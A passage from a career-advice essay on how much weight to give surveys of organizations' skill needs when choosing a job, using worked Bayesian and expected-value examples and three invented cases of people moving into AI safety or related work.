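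Oh and colleagues objected to several of these choices, and read the article as opposing any adjustment in studies of existing staff. In reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* says that researchers should adjust when they have the necessary information, but that many older studies don't report how the employer originally chose its staff. But without an adjustment, the estimates may be too low. A job seeker doesn't need to settle the argument, because even with the 1998 figure for work samples, the higher scorer of two candidates would do the job better only 68% of the time.

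Averages also hide large differences between workplaces. Huffcutt and Murphy urge readers to look beyond the average in *Structured interviews*, a commentary on the 2023 article. In roughly one setting in ten, the correlation falls below about 0.18 for structured interviews and below 0.21 for work samples, so the method that is best on average isn't always the safest.

Employers rarely rely on just one of these methods, all of which the career guide calls "pretty bad". Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of up to five common methods and found an average correlation of 0.47, close to the 0.51 that the older figures implied. A job seeker can also combine methods, by trying a sample of the work and asking people who hire detailed questions.

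Fit matters less in choosing a job when performance is hard to predict. Suppose a person scores at the 90th percentile on a test that has a correlation of 0.4 with performance. They can expect to produce about 60% more than a typical person if output in the job varies as much as career citations do, but only about 16% more if it varies as much as cooks' output does.

### How much to discount a reported need

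Surveys are also imperfect predictors, so readers should treat the differences they report as smaller than they appear. In an invented example, a survey reports that organizations need one role three times as much as another. No real survey of skills has given such a ratio, but readers often treat rankings as if they gave one.

The calculation uses logarithms to base 10, which turn ratios into differences. A factor of 10 becomes 1, a factor of 3 becomes 0.48, and equal need becomes 0. It has three inputs, each a standard deviation:

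- True differences between roles, 0.3. Before seeing the survey, the reader thinks that either role could be the more needed, and that the gap is probably less than a factor of two.
- Sampling error, 0.12. Different respondents would have given a somewhat different average. This figure would be right for 25 people whose individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, because 0.6 divided by the square root of 25 is 0.12. Such answers would mostly span a little over two orders of magnitude, much like the hiring values in the 2024 survey.
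- Shared bias, 0.4. All the respondents may be wrong in the same direction, for example because they come from similar organizations or have read the same articles. An error of this size is a factor of 2.5.

The weight the survey deserves is the variance of the true differences divided by the total variance:

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.12² + 0.4²) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0144 + 0.16) = 0.34

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.34 gives 0.16, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.45. So the reader's best guess is that organizations need the first role about 45% more than the second, but there is still about a one in four chance that they need the second role more.

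The result depends heavily on the shared bias:

| Shared bias | As a factor | Weight given to the survey | A threefold difference becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.19 | 1.24 |

Surveying more people of the same kind hardly helps. With a shared bias of 0.4, an unlimited number of respondents would raise the final factor only from 1.45 to 1.49. A second source that also reported a threefold difference would raise it to about 1.75 if its errors were as large as the survey's but unrelated to them. Job advertisements might be such a source, as long as the survey's respondents didn't write them.

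Someone who thinks that roles truly differ a lot should give the survey more weight. If the first input were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the survey's weight would be 0.67, and the threefold difference would shrink only to 2.1. People who put need first and people who put fit first disagree mainly about how much roles truly differ. A survey can't settle that disagreement, because the first input is what the reader believed before seeing the survey.

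With the original inputs, the discounted need (1.45) is about as large as the advantage that a very good test result might predict in research (1.6). Neither is large enough to settle most choices alone.

### A 5% chance against a 15% chance

Suppose someone is deciding whether to prepare for a job in grantmaking or operations. Organizations report in a survey that they need grantmakers three times as much as operations staff. The applicant estimates a 5% chance of an offer in grantmaking and 15% in operations, and expects to do either job equally well. Suppose also that the value they would add in the operations job, beyond what the runner-up would have added, is 1 unit.

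At face value the options are equal, since 3 × 5% and 1 × 15% both come to 0.15. After the discount, grantmaking is worth 1.45 × 5%, or about 0.07, roughly half as much as operations. Grantmaking would match operations if the applicant had a 10.3% chance of the offer or, at a 5% chance, if the survey showed a 25-fold difference in need. Even if the survey had no shared bias, operations would still be slightly better, because 2.6 × 5% is 0.13, which is less than 0.15.

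The comparison matters only if the applicant can't apply for both jobs. If each application takes an afternoon, they should send both. Assuming that the two chances are independent and that the applicant would take the grantmaking job if offered it, applying for both is worth about 0.21.

Rejection is by far the most likely result, but the example so far assigns no value to what the applicant does afterward. The next table adds a value for that fallback.

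| Situation | Preparing for grantmaking | Preparing for operations |
|---|---|---|
| No useful fallback | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Fallback worth 0.3 after either | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Fallback worth 0.4 after grantmaking, 0.3 after operations | 0.45 | 0.41 |

In the last row, preparing for grantmaking becomes the better choice, although the chance of getting the job is still only 5%. The two choices are equally good when the fallback is worth 0.35. A small improvement in the fallback can therefore matter more than all the survey's findings about need.

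That is a strong reason to build skills that several employers want. 80,000 Hours usually recommends taking a job to prepare for work at effective altruist organizations only if the job also prepares you for other paths. Its example is research at a think tank, which also leads to careers in policy.

A very good fallback also makes a long shot less risky. If the fallback were worth 0.8 either way, grantmaking would be slightly better, since the applicant would lose little by missing the operations job.

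### Two opposite mistakes

Some readers pursue whichever skill a survey ranks highest. This can take up a lot of time, as it did for the blogger agent18, who spent a year on a data science course. These readers treat the ranking as a measure of how much more good they would do, and ignore their own chance of getting a job offer. They may also retrain several times, because the top skill can change from one survey to the next.

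Surveys are weak evidence, but a weight of 0.34 is enough to decide between two options that otherwise look equally good. The reader in the example should choose the one that the survey favours, since it has about a three in four chance of being the more needed. Readers who dismiss surveys altogether because they are weak also rely more on what they and their friends already know. A software engineer might never consider information security, for example, although AI companies often advertise jobs in it.

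### A procedure for making the choice

The career guide compares choosing a career to testing a hypothesis. Adding survey results to its method gives five steps.

1. List the jobs you might realistically do, and rank them by how well you think they would suit you and how much good they would do.
2. Read two or three recent surveys and add one or two options that you had overlooked. Don't remove an option just because it ranks low.
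3. Ask two or three hiring managers in each of the leading fields specific questions.
4. Test your best options, starting with the cheapest tests.
5. Set a date to stop investigating, and choose the best option you have by then.

Hiring managers may answer a general question such as "Do you need people like me?" with polite encouragement. Questions about real applicants are harder to answer that way:

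- "If I had applied in your last round, at which stage would you probably have rejected me, and why?"
- "What did the person you hired do better than the runner-up?"
- "What would your other good applicants do if you hired me?"
- "What could I finish in the next month that would change your mind about me?"
- "Which of this job's skills would another employer also pay for?"

The third question comes from 80,000 Hours' advice on comparative advantage. A manager may not know the answer, but you would add more by taking the job if the runner-up already has an equally useful offer. The career guide recommends averaging at least five people's opinions to predict whether you would succeed. Two or three managers can tell you what a job requires, but you would need more opinions before ruling out a career.

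The guide also suggests an order for the tests. Someone could spend two to five hours reading about the job, two talking to a person who does it, two talking to a friend, and 20 on three more conversations and a book or two, for a total of less than 30 hours. Next comes a project lasting one to four weeks, such as volunteering or making a round of applications. Only after that should they consider an internship or a degree, which could take two years.

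A single rejection is weak evidence of poor fit. Suppose an applicant thinks they are equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 20% chance of an offer from each application, or a weak one, with a 2% chance. After one rejection, the probability that they are strong falls only from 50% to 45%. After five it is 27%, and after ten it is 12%. These figures assume that employers judge independently. A feedback call or an invitation to a final interview could be more informative than several form rejections.

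The guide advises people to stop investigating when their best guess stops changing or they have used up the time they set aside, even if they still feel very unsure. More research is worthwhile before starting medical school than before taking a job they could easily leave.

### Three invented cases

#### A student

A final-year mathematics student wants to work on AI safety and plans to apply only for research fellowships. She reads in Barnes's survey that employers struggle to find people with policy experience, and that one to three years of it is plenty. She had never considered policy, so she adds it to her options.

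She talks to two people who work in government, then spends two weeks responding to a public consultation and two more reproducing a published machine learning experiment. She puts both online, since Barnes's respondents strongly recommended working in public. Two hiring managers in each field look at her work. The policy managers would interview her, while the research managers think her experiment is competent but slow.

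These are only two work samples, so she doesn't give up on research. She applies for both kinds of job until the end of March and gets one offer, a two-year post as a government analyst. She accepts it because it would also help her get jobs outside AI. *The career and the community* argues that after a couple of years on a path, people should have a much clearer idea of whether they could go far in it, and that if they couldn't, they can take their new expertise elsewhere. The shortage may have eased by the time she has trained, but she will still have the experience.

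#### A mid-career operations manager

A man who has run a hospital's operations for 15 years reads that AI safety organizations can't find experienced operations staff. His record shows he can do this kind of work, so he has little reason to test that again. He doesn't know whether he could learn enough about AI safety or convince employers that he had.

He takes an introductory course in the evenings and asks three hiring managers at what stage they would have rejected him. Two say the first stage, because his application listed 15 years of duties and didn't mention AI. He rewrites the application around two problems he solved at the hospital and adds a short plan for safely doubling a research nonprofit's staff.

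He keeps his job and decides to stop applying after ten applications or nine months. Four employers reject him early, but the fifth offers him a four-week contract, which he completes during his annual leave. The work goes well and the director offers him a permanent post. If all ten had rejected him, he would have lost some evenings but still had his salary.

#### An employed researcher

A researcher has worked at a small AI safety organization for five years. She reads that the field is short of research managers, and another organization invites her to apply for a management job. Her chance of an offer is good, so her main question is how good a manager she would be.

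Suppose again that a survey reports three times as much need for managers and she discounts that to 1.45 times. The move breaks even if her performance relative to a typical manager is 69% of her performance relative to a typical researcher. She knows she is a good researcher, perhaps 50% better than typical, so she would need to be about 3% better than a typical manager.

Her research record may also depend partly on her current colleagues. The career guide cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in their industry's rankings after another firm hired them.

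Before deciding, she asks her own director to let her supervise two junior researchers for three months. Both finish their projects, but they tell the director that she rewrote much of their code. A colleague who supervised two others did little of their work and enjoyed the job more. Like Todd and Matt, she and her colleague can compare themselves directly. She stays in research, and her colleague applies for the management job.
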